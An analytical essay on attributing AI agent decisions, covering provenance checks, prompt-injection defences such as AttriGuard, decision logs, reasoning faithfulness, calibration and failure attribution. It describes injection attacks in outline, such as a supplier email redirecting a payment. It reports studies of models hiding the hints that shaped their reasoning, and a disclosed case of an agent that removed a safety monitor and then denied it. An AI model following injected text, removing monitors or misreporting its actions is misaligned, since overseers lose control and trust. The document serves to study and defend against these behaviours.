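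Matching can also succeed by chance. ToolFence accepts a value from a named tool if the value appears in that tool's output during the session. If Ms Ortiz had bought an $80 vase along with her $80 lamp, a refund of $80 would match the order whichever item the agent meant to refund. Values such as 1, 10 or "true" will match something in almost any long run. Matching the field as well as the value helps, because an amount then has to come from a price rather than a house number.

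Even a correctly identified source may not show who made the decision. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the user authorises an email to one address, but the agent takes a different address from a source the system trusts. A check on the source passes, although the user never authorised that recipient.

### Comparing an action with an alternative

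*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides everything the agent can see into two groups. Trusted context, *K*, comes from the user and the deployment, and includes the request, the policy and the tool interface. External context, *G*, is whatever the agent reads while it works. An action is admissible if *K* permits its operation and target, and *K* or *G* supports its arguments. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, the invoice can supply the amount but can't change the recipient, even if it says to pay account C.

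PROVISO is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples rather than applying this rule mechanically. It compares the action the agent proposed with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way to carry out the task, and predicts which will turn out better. Each piece of input text carries a tag for its group, so the same sentence can count differently when it comes from the user than when it comes from an invoice. On a benchmark of tool calls, PROVISO missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones.

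On AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, attackers reached their goal in 0.28% of cases. This result is weaker evidence about the separation of sources than it might seem, because the external text entered as part of the two candidate runs instead of as its own group. A smaller experiment with payments gives more direct evidence. When Yan and colleagues prevented the network from returning to the text after it had compared the sources, the share of good outcomes fell from 88.5% to 78.5%. The drop was larger where trusted and external text disagreed.

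PROVISO would contribute little to a record of who decided. It returns a choice between two actions without giving a reason. *K* groups the user and the operator together, so a standing instruction looks the same as a request. Anything the agent writes after reading external text counts as external, which leaves no label for the agent's own ideas. Yan and colleagues had to train PROVISO separately for each benchmark, and a shop is unlikely to have thousands of refunds labeled as having good or bad outcomes.

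### Replaying a step with weaker outside text

Matching can show where a value might have come from, but not what led the agent to make the call. Counterfactual replay tests this directly by running a step again with one input changed and checking whether the agent does the same thing.

He and colleagues use replay to sort tool calls into two classes. A call is "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far in the run. It is "observation-driven" if it needed more influence from outside text than the task warrants. They measure that influence as the control effect of the outside text on a call *c*:

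```
CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)
```

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the text, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability that it would make the call if the text could still inform it but not steer it. Suppose an agent that reads the supplier's email pays the new account 90% of the time, but would do so only 1% of the time if the email couldn't steer it. The control effect is then ln(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5. For a routine lookup whose probability falls from 90% to 85%, it is ln(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06.

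Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard, the program that He and colleagues built, approximates the comparison with one extra run of each step:

1. The agent proposes a call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. Another model rewrites the outside text so that it keeps its facts but loses its force. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into reports, so that an order to send a document becomes a remark that, according to the text, someone should send it. A stricter setting also weakens words that present an action as necessary.
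3. The agent's model receives the user's task, the agent's real earlier actions and the rewritten text, and proposes a next call. AttriGuard doesn't carry out this second call.
4. AttriGuard compares the two proposals. If no call in the replay uses the same tool, the original fails. If one has the same tool and arguments, the original passes. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original still fits the user's task.
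5. A call that passes runs as normal. For one that fails, the agent gets an empty result and a warning.

The earlier actions stay fixed because, if the agent chose them freely in each run, the two runs would soon diverge for harmless reasons. The rewriting is the same for every call because tailoring it to one call would require already knowing which words caused that call.

He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models. Without AttriGuard, four standard attacks succeeded on average in 16.9% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% with Llama 3.3 70B, but none succeeded once it was on. Performance on ordinary tasks mostly fell only a little. The main exception was Llama's performance on travel tasks, which fell by roughly 20%. Some of those tasks need as many as 18 tool calls, and each call is another chance for AttriGuard to mistake a harmless difference for an attack. AttriGuard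 also made tasks take about three times as long and roughly doubled the amount of text Llama processed.

Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked did somewhat better. Given 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, they succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Against three other defences on Gemini, attacks succeeded in 30% to 82% of the same cases. Li and colleagues later tested AttriGuard against other kinds of attack, using the model Qwen3-max. It again stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but attacks that unfold over many steps succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival program, which itself let through 29.4% of those multi-step attacks.

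### Calls with more than one cause

In all the successful attacks that He and colleagues examined, the attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a certain website, which could pass for a sensible step in the user's task. A mild remark that the site had more information was enough, and because the remark contained no commands, the rewriting had nothing to weaken. The user's task and the attacker's text were both reasons for the agent to visit the site, and a replay that weakens only one of them can't show how much each contributed.

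The same thing happens when there is no attacker. The shop's standing instructions say to refund Ms Ortiz's card, and the agent would probably have done so anyway. Suppose someone replays that step without the rule and the refund still goes to her card. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent chose the method, because the rule allowed no other. Replay shows what affected the agent's behaviour, but whether a decision was specified depends on what the instructions allowed. The two usually agree, but when an instruction matches what the agent would do anyway, only a comparison with the instructions gives the right label.

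Users can also deliberately let outside text determine part of a decision. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page determines the recipient, but the user wrote the rule, so a record should name the user as the source of the decision and the page as the source of the fact it depended on. A request to "complete the to-do list in this file" hands over much more, since anyone who can edit the file can choose the tasks. He and colleagues left such cases out of their tests, reasoning that the user has authorised the text to determine what the agent does.

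AttriGuard has a bigger limitation for recording the agent's own choices. It only separates outside text from everything else, so "intent-supported" covers both what the user wanted and what the agent thought of. If the agent offers vouchers out of habit, it will offer one in the replay too, and AttriGuard will label the offer "intent-supported". The software could detect some of the agent's own choices by replaying the step several times with nothing changed. If the refund is sometimes $80 and sometimes $86, the instructions evidently don't settle the amount. But getting the same amount every time doesn't show that the instructions settle it, because an agent can fill a gap the same way each time.

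Unchanged replays are necessary in any case, since agents vary from run to run. He and colleagues still saw occasional differences after turning off random sampling. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which uses replay to diagnose failures, pairs each changed run with a placebo run so that an agent's luck on a second try doesn't count as an effect of the change. The tested step may also come after the decision was made. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the call that issues a refund only carries out a decision from the step before. AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions in the replay, so an agent that has already written down a decision will tend to make the later call again.

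### Recording links without claiming causes

Some systems avoid these problems by recording only the connections that software can observe. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a layer of software between an agent and the files, tools and services it uses. For each operation, this layer stores a tree of links from the model call to the tool call, the permission that allowed it, any human response, and the effect. Zhang contrasts these links with AttriGuard's results and doesn't claim that the links show why the model acted. A complete set of links means only that no required record is missing, not that the action was safe or that the model reasoned correctly.

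For each model call, Agent libOS also records which stored items the software included or left out, and why. For each included item, it records whether the model received it word for word, condensed or cut short. These records help with attribution because they would reveal any instruction the software dropped when it shortened a long conversation.

Agent libOS deliberately applies too many labels rather than too few. Once a model has read an item, its output carries that item's label, even if the model appears not to have used the item. This helps prevent leaks, but after the agent reads Ms Ortiz's complaint, the complaint counts as a possible source for every part of the refund and the email. In Zhang's tests, every effect in 33 scripted tasks had a matching audit record. The scripts left the model nothing to decide, so the result shows that the record-keeping works but doesn't show whether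 a reader could use the records to find out who made a choice.

The two kinds of record work best together. Observed links can rule sources out, because a model can't have taken a value from a message it never received. Matching and replay can then rank the sources that remain.

### The refund, field by field

The table shows what these checks would find in an ordinary task, Ms Ortiz's refund. It applies ProvenanceGuard's questions about arguments and alternatives to the refund and the email. ProvenanceGuard would skip the customer search and the order lookup because they only read information.

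| Field | Evidence in the context | Alternative still open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number, 20417 | Customer and order data | None | Has a source |
| Amount, $80 | Price of the lamp in the order | $86, with delivery | The figure has a source, but leaving out delivery does not |
| Method, her card | Standing instructions | None, if the check includes them | Has a source only if the check includes them |
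| Email recipient | Customer data | None | Has a source |
| Voucher, 10% off | None | No voucher, or another percentage | No source |

The voucher is the only item with no source, and the one ProvenanceGuard is most likely to miss. It is in the email's body, which counts as generative, so the program doesn't look for evidence behind it. The search for alternatives might catch it, but only if the judge treats an email without a voucher as a different action rather than the same action in different words. AttriGuard would probably let the email through, because the agent would write a similar one in the replay and the judge would find it consistent with the request to write to her.

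The shop could fix this by making discounts a separate field in the email tool, or by adding a voucher tool. The 10% would then be checked like any other argument, and the check would find nothing in the request, the order or the standing instructions to support it. The same fix would help with any other commitment an agent can make in free text, such as a delivery date or an admission of fault.

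The amount would pass ProvenanceGuard's check on arguments because it appears in the order. The search for alternatives should stop it if the judge identifies the $6 delivery charge as something the request could cover.

The opposite error is possible with the refund method. She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with access to the request, the tool descriptions and the history, but not the operator's instructions, which they say developers can add. Without those instructions, the choice of the card would appear to have no source, and the record would wrongly attribute the shop's rule to the agent.

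These checks are weakest for coding agents like the one Nikos used. Software can look for the source of the file name in an edit, but the agent generates the code, so ProvenanceGuard wouldn't look for a source for the review policy that the code implemented.

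## Having the agent report its choices and doubts

Source checks would probably miss a choice like Nikos's review policy, so it is simpler to have the agent list what it decided. However, that list may be wrong or incomplete, just as an agent's account of its reasons may be.

Agents report on their own work in three main forms:

- A plan trace is the record of the steps an agent said it would take and of its later changes to them.
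- An assumption record is a structured entry that names one discretionary choice, its alternatives and what it affects.
- An uncertainty flag is a mark that the agent or its software puts on a choice to say that it may be wrong or unwanted.

### Comparing the plan with the run

Many agents write a list of steps before they start and revise it as they go. If the software saves each version with a timestamp, a reader can work out when a choice first appeared. Suppose the shop's agent plans to find Ms Ortiz, find her order, refund the lamp and send an apology, but the email it sends also offers a voucher. The agent probably thought of the voucher while writing the email. If "offer 10% off" was instead in the first plan, written before the agent opened her complaint, the idea can't have come from the complaint.

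A plan won't reveal choices smaller than a step. "Refund the lamp" describes a refund of $80 as well as one of $86.

A plan also differs from the reasoning that a model produces before it answers. In a since-replaced version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) explained that users and developers don't see this reasoning, except possibly in summary, because it may contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies and because competitors could benefit from it. Claude Code likewise strips extended thinking from its logs. A plan trace therefore normally contains only what the agent wrote for other people to read.

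When one agent hands a plan to another, it should also pass on the points that are still unsettled. Microsoft's *Reasoning and Handoff*, which documents a framework for coding agents, describes a handoff with separate lists for assumptions that the next phase has to validate, decisions still pending, and information that the agent deliberately left out, with the reason. The next phase starts without the earlier conversation and reads its material from files, so if an assumption is in the specification but not on the list, the next agent can mistake it for a requirement.

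### The fields of a decision log

Osmani (2024), in *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding*, suggested telling a coding agent to keep a file of what it did, how and why. He warned developers to review the file regularly because they were still responsible for its accuracy. Later tools replaced the free-form notes with fixed fields. Agno's *Decision Log* documents one such format, for a framework for building agents. The table compares this format with Microsoft's log and the records that Wu's AssumptionMiner produces.

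| What the field holds | Agno | Microsoft | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice | Decision | Decision | Description |
| Alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reason | Reasoning | Justification, and the principle applied | Rationale |
| Confidence | 0 to 1 | High, medium or low | 0 to 1 |
| Effects | Outcome, which someone adds later | No field | Lines of code, and severity |
| Who decided | No field | No field | No field |

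The confidence fields differ in what they measure. Wu's is the extractor's confidence in the record itself, so a high value means the assumption is probably in the code. Agno and Microsoft define theirs only as how confident or certain the agent is. None of the three is defined as the chance that the user would agree with the choice, which is what a supervisor would most want to know.

The last row is empty because these formats treat every entry as the agent's decision. That is true by definition for Wu's records, which exclude anything the request states, but not for a general log. If the shop's agent records "refunded the card, because of shop policy", the operator made that decision. Microsoft's field for the principle applied comes closest to recording a decision's source, since an entry that cites a specific rule probably follows from a standing instruction. But a principle such as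 "keep it simple" leaves the agent to decide nearly everything.

In Agno, the agent decides which choices are significant enough to log. Nikos's agent might never have logged the review policy, because it may not have treated the policy as a choice. Agno tells developers to use separate tracing if they need a record of every event.

Agno also inserts recent decisions into the agent's system prompt so that the agent can learn from them. This carries the same risk as GitLab's shared log, but the risk is greater because the system prompt normally contains standing instructions too. If the agent logs Ms Ortiz's voucher and offers another in the next run, software that traces sources may attribute the second voucher to the operator. Each inserted entry therefore needs a label marking it as the agent's own unconfirmed choice.

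A fuller record of the voucher might look like this:

```
choice:              offered 10% off her next order
alternatives:        no voucher; another percentage
reason given:        apology for the damage
affects:             email to Ms Ortiz; cost to the shop
proposed by:         agent
selected by:         agent
instruction behind:  none found
approval:            employee, whole email only
chance user agrees:  0.6
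```

The software, rather than the agent, should fill in the approval and check the line about instructions against the saved prompts. Only the agent can supply the reason, so that field is called "reason given".

### How AssumptionMiner finds and revises assumptions

AssumptionMiner doesn't leave it to the agent to decide what is worth logging. It examines the finished program in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model receives the request and the code. It lists every design decision that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each, and then turns the list into records.
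2. **Link to code.** An ordinary program takes keywords from each record and looks for them in the code's syntax tree, which breaks the code into nested parts such as assignments and function calls. It searches only the kinds of part that suit the record. For a record about errors, these include the blocks that handle errors.
3. **Review.** The developer sees each record as a card, coloured by severity, and can highlight the linked lines. To change a decision, the developer rewrites its description or picks one of the alternatives.
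4. **Regenerate.** A model receives the revised decision, the linked lines and up to five lines on either side, and rewrites that part. The rest of the program stays as it was.

Wu describes the records as a product of code generation, but the published procedure extracts them from existing code. The extraction doesn't rely on the coding model's own account of its choices, and a different model can do it. This makes AssumptionMiner more like an inspection than a self-report, so it partly avoids the problem of agents that give false accounts. The exception is the rationale field, because a model that didn't write the code can only guess why the other model made a choice.

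### What an F1 of 0.816 means

Wu tested AssumptionMiner on 180 programming tasks against a reference list of 676 assumptions. Two standard sets of short exercises supplied 150 of the tasks, and Wu wrote the other 30. Among models not used to write the reference list, the best result was an F1 of 0.816, from combining two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the listed assumptions that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference assumptions that the program found. The two models listed 689 assumptions, of which about 557 matched the reference list. Precision was therefore about 557/689, or 0.81, and recall about 557/676, or 0.82. F1 is their harmonic mean:

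```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.810 × 0.823 / (0.810 + 0.823)
   ≈ 0.816
```

The harmonic mean is low if either measure is low. A program that listed one correct assumption and missed the other 675 would have perfect precision but an F1 of 0.003.

The score of 0.816 is based on a loose definition of a match. Wu sorted assumptions into six categories, such as data format, error policy and security, and counted a listed assumption as correct if it shared a category with a reference assumption for the same task that had not already been matched. For example, if the reference assumption is that a function returns an empty list when it finds nothing, a listed assumption about a different error would still match. When Wu also required the description to refer to the same decision, F1 fell to 0.662.

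The stricter score is the relevant one for attribution, because a record that names the wrong decision is of little use. The score is only approximate, because Wu tested whether two descriptions meant the same thing by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. At the chosen threshold, this method agreed with a person's judgement on 24 of 30 pairs.

Both scores also depend on the reference list, which GPT-4o wrote. People checked only the 30 new tasks, which left 109 verified assumptions. If GPT-4o overlooked an assumption in one of the other tasks, missing it did not lower any recall score, so the true recall may be lower. GPT-4o scored 0.884, or 0.806 under the stricter rule, but it was compared with its own list.

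The most serious assumptions, those about security or data storage, were also the rarest. They made up only 13 of the 676, and all 13 were in Wu's own tasks. The best open-weight model reached an F1 of 0.53 on security and 0.67 on storage, though with so few cases these figures could easily change. One line the extractor missed was `users = {}`, which keeps the list of users only in memory but contains no wording that suggests storage.

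Simpler methods did much worse. Reading only the comments in the code gave an F1 of 0.225, so the comments seldom mention these decisions. In an early trial on the 30 new tasks, having a model write the questions it would ask before coding gave 0.37, against 0.59 for the extraction prompt. Many of the questions were about decisions that might have come up, rather than ones the code had settled.

Linking and regeneration were less reliable than extraction. The default method linked human-verified assumptions to the right lines 56.9% of the time, allowing some error at the edges. Using a language model raised this to 64.2%. Regeneration changed less of the original program than having a model edit the whole program, but only 83.3% of the revised programs compiled, compared with all of those from the other methods. Most failures happened because one decision depended on another. For instance,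 after a switch from MD5 to a stronger hash, the code for rejecting a wrong password was no longer compatible. Even a program that compiles may not carry out the revised decision.

Better models would probably improve all these numbers, but decisions would still depend on one another. This also matters to someone who only reads the records, because a developer who rejects one assumption needs to know which others relied on it. Wu's records have no field for that.

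### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Inspecting the code can show what the agent chose. To learn why, people usually read the agent's own explanation, but several experiments show that such explanations can omit what affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was right. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An agent would make the same kind of omission if it paid into a new account because of a supplier's email and then explained the payment without mentioning the email.

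Models can also invent reasons without any hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models said yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this for 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it for only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. The newer, stronger model did much better here, although it had often failed to mention the hints in the other test. The inconsistent answers are similar to an agent's habits from training. A model that tends to choose single-blind review can probably argue well for it, whether or not that argument influenced the choice.

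Written reasoning is better evidence when the model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs for a calculation from reasoning that only justifies an answer. In its experiments, models struggled to hide what they were doing when a forbidden task was hard enough to need several written steps. By this argument, the steps an agent wrote down to split an invoice among twelve accounts are fairly trustworthy, but its stated reason for offering a voucher is not, because it could have offered one without any reasoning.

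All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. It would still be unwise to assume that a newer model's reasons are complete without testing it.

### Training a model to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI researchers Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's self-reports more honest by training it to add a "confession" after its normal answer. The confession is supposed to report fully whether the answer complied with the letter and spirit of the model's instructions. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it.

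They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of violations it did not confess must be higher. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, because the model often confessed even without it.

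Confessions would help record broken instructions, such as when the user wrote "no discounts" and the agent offered a voucher anyway. They are less suited to discretionary choices, which break no instruction. An honest confession about Ms Ortiz's refund could leave out the voucher unless someone had also asked the agent to report its judgement calls. The agent also has to recognise that it made a choice, so it would not report a decision about double-blind review if it had never considered that option.

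Agents can also misreport something much more serious than a voucher. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Self-reports should therefore supplement the log of tool calls and never replace it. Software can compare the two and alert a person when a report omits a logged action.

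### Asking the agent how sure it is

The simplest way to flag uncertain choices is to ask the agent for the probability that each one is right. This is useful only if the agent is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure of each of 50 choices, and users change 15 of them. It was right 70% of the time, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

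Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident at all three stages. Some that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Estimates improved when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs in the work instead of just judging it. A company could similarly ask the agent to name the decision its user is most likely to reject.

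An agent's confidence that it can finish a task is different from its confidence that the user would approve of a choice. Nikos's agent could have been right to be 99% sure that the website would work, but no software test can establish what Nikos would have preferred. A company therefore has to check an agent's confidence about approval against users' reactions. If users keep only 70% of the choices that an agent rates at 90%, the software can treat a rating of 90% as 70%. The correction will probably be too small, because users also keep choices they never noticed.

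### Ten runs and 1.30 bits

Repeated runs, which can expose a gap in the instructions, also give a measure of doubt. Suppose a developer gives Nikos's request to the agent ten times and stops each run before it changes any files. Six plans use single-blind review, three use double-blind and one uses open review. The spread can be summed up as entropy, which is measured in bits. To calculate it, the developer multiplies each option's share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

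```
H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1)
  = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332
  ≈ 1.30 bits
```

Entropy is zero when every run agrees. With three options, it reaches its maximum of about 1.58 bits when the runs split evenly. A result of 1.30 bits is therefore high, and good evidence that the request doesn't settle the review policy.

The developer must first group the plans by meaning, because ten plans could describe single-blind review in ten different ways. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to group answers to questions by meaning, and then calculated entropy over the groups.

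Now suppose all ten plans use single-blind review. The only share is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is zero bits. It would also be zero if Nikos had asked for single-blind review, even though the choice would then be his rather than the agent's. High entropy can therefore reveal a discretionary choice, but low entropy can't rule one out.

Using only a few runs adds to the problem. An option that the agent picks 10% of the time will be missing from all ten runs about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). More runs would make this less likely, but they wouldn't help if the agent always makes the same choice. In that case, it is better to ask a second model whether double-blind review would also have satisfied the request. Running several different models may also help, if they don't all have the same default.

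Generating ten plans costs roughly ten times as much as generating one, so it makes sense to keep repeated runs for choices where a mistake would be serious.

### When to ask, flag or proceed

When an agent finds a gap in its instructions, it can ask the user, make a choice and flag it, or make a choice and say nothing. A reasonable rule is to take the option with the best expected outcome.

Let *p* be the chance that the user would want something other than the agent's choice. If the agent proceeds without comment, the expected loss is *p* times the loss from a wrong choice that nobody notices. If it flags the choice, the user spends time reading the flag, and the expected loss is *p* times whatever loss remains after the user has corrected the mistake. If it asks, it interrupts the user and delays the work.

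The table applies this to the shop, with invented numbers. A question costs $2 of the employee's time and a flag costs $0.20. The agent acts without waiting for approval, and the employee reads any flags afterwards.

| Choice | *p* | Loss if unnoticed | Loss after a flag | Proceed | Flag | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear" or "Hello" in the email | 2% | $1 | $1 | $0.02 | $0.22 | $2 | Proceed |
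| Leaving out the delivery charge | 30% | $10 | $1 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $2 | Flag |
| Offering the voucher | 40% | $8 | $8 | $3.20 | $3.40 | $2 | Ask |
| Paying a supplier's new account | 2% | $9,000 | $9,000 | $180.00 | $180.20 | $2 | Ask |

A flag is suitable for the delivery charge because the employee can easily send Ms Ortiz another $6. It doesn't help with the voucher or the supplier, because the shop can't take back an offer it has emailed or, in this example, recover the supplier payment. The case for asking is by far the strongest for the supplier's account, even though the agent is probably right about it. Asking costs less than proceeding when *p* exceeds the cost of the question divided by the loss. That threshold is 25% for the voucher and about 0.02% for the supplier.

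This rule fails when the agent is overconfident. If the agent thought there was only a 10% chance that the employee would object to the voucher, it would calculate an expected cost of $0.80 and send the offer without asking. In the supplier case, no agent's estimate is accurate enough to tell 0.01% from 0.1%. Operators should therefore require the agent to ask before making payments to new accounts, permanent deletions or commitments to outsiders whenever its instructions don't settle the point, however sure it is.

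People may tire of questions, as some did in the Aporia study, so later questions can burden them more than early ones and get less useful answers. An agent can reduce this burden by grouping related questions and working on other parts of the task while it waits for answers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI doesn't want its models to ask about every gap in their instructions. Its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec said that agents are expected to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, also stresses good judgement in situations that instructions don't address.

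The October version does set limits on silent choices. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the update, explains that the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. One example in the Spec is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed, which agrees with the last row of the table. The model also shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

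日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions, reports that another rule, on side effects, requires the model to get explicit and specific permission before it imposes a substantial burden that the request doesn't naturally imply. The Spec also covers conflicts between instructions a user gives at different times, such as when a user who once asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets now wants a lava cake. Placing the order straight away would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would apply it too strictly. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. The user's answer would put a clear confirmation on record, which neither ordering straight away nor refusing would do.

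OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference. Because of the change, a user may have permitted the agent to skip these checks, and a record that omits that instruction would make the agent look careless.

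A passage that Mowshowitz quotes comes closest to a rule about attribution. The model may predict what users would decide after more thought, but must not treat that prediction as a decision they have already made. If an agent is 95% sure that Nikos wants double-blind review and builds it without asking, the agent made the choice, and the record should attribute it to the agent even if Nikos is delighted with the result.

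Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives similar advice but puts more emphasis on the time lost by waiting. It says Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid stopping, such as putting a question to a person and carrying on with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. In the table's terms, a reversible choice has a smaller loss after a flag, so an agent that works this way can flag some choices it would otherwise have to ask about. The constitution also says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, and about how confident it is.

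The two companies would probably agree on the supplier's bank account and the greeting. The voucher is harder because it is cheap, well meant and can't be withdrawn, and a model could reasonably treat it as either good service or an unrequested expense. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. An operator who cares about vouchers would do better to write a rule about them.

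Neither document guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. KIberblick suggests that teams check by asking the model why it personalised an answer, but the model's explanation may leave out the real cause. A company would learn more by writing twenty requests, each with one known gap, and counting how often the agent asks about the gap, fills it and says so, or fills it without comment.

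## Finding which decision caused a failure

Suppose Ms Ortiz replies to the shop's email that she paid $86 for the lamp and its delivery but got back only $80. Somebody at the shop has to find the decision that left her $6 short and make sure the next customer gets the full amount. A record of choices and their sources makes this much easier, although knowing the source of a choice isn't enough to show that the choice caused the failure.

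### From the complaint to a fix

The shop can work backwards from the complaint in five steps:

1. Describe the bad outcome in a form that someone can check. "The refund was wrong" is too vague, but anyone can look at a run and see whether it left out the delivery charge.
2. List the choices before that point that could have affected it. The amount is a suspect. The voucher isn't, because the agent offered it after paying the refund.
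3. Label each suspect with its source.
4. Test the suspects by running the task again with one of them changed.
5. Change the instructions or the agent, then repeat the test.

The label matters most in the last step. The table shows how the fix for the same $80 refund would depend on where the figure came from.

| Source of the decision to pay $80 | What to change |
|---|---|
| The employee asked for $80 | The employee's understanding of the shop's policy |
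| The employee confirmed $80 when the agent asked | The question, if it didn't mention delivery |
| A standing instruction excludes delivery | The instruction |
| The order wrongly showed a total of $80 | The order data, and whatever produced it |
| A courier's email said delivery was not refundable | The agent's freedom to act on such emails |
| The agent filled a gap in its instructions | The instructions, or the agent's rule for when to ask |
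| The agent ignored an instruction to include delivery | The agent, or a program that checks refunds |

The last two rows would produce the same tool call but may need different fixes. One sentence from the shop may be enough if no instruction covered delivery, but repeating an existing instruction is unlikely to help much. New instructions can also cause trouble, so it is worth testing a new rule before relying on it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

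### Looking for the mistake in a transcript

The cheapest test is to give a language model the transcript and ask where the run went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, measures how well this works on failed runs by teams of agents. Each run has a label for its "decisive error", which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define as the earliest step that meets this condition:

```
t* = min { t : correcting step t and rerunning from there gives success }
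```

Only the agents' actions can be decisive errors under this definition. If the employee had asked for the wrong refund, a judge would still have to blame one of the agent's steps, so the shop has to check the employee's instructions separately.

*Causal Agent Replay* reports that the best early method identified the step that caused a failure about 14% of the time. This was close to guessing, since Jin and colleagues found that a random pick was right 16.4% of the time on the benchmark's shorter runs and 5.8% on its longer ones.

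Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra identified the step at fault in 52% of the short runs, which average 9 steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of the long runs, which average 29. These percentages fit 33 of 63 runs and 11 of 28, so small differences between models mean little. Models are better at identifying the agent at fault. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs but the right step in only 36%.

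The internal activity of some models also seems to contain information that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% at best for the model's own answers. *ReCast* trains a larger classifier of this sort, which scored 45% and 33% on the two parts of Who&When, and 91% on a newer benchmark after training on part of that benchmark.

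That 91% is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. Xu and Gao found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) that the injection leaves traces. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a classifier that saw only one step at a time identified the error 95% to 100% of the time. Untrained judges scored only 56% to 59% on one of those systems. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. Natural failures don't have these traces, so the scores on Who&When are probably a better guide to what a shop could expect.

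A judge that misses the exact step may still narrow the search. In *DeFA* (2026), models that read a run step by step identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When runs and came within three steps in about 60%. Coming that close helps in a run of 100 steps but rules out very little in a run of nine. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and says much of the models' apparent weakness comes from benchmarks that accept only one. A reasonable person could blame the missing $6 on the vague request, the lack of a rule or the agent that guessed.

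### Restarting the agent from each step

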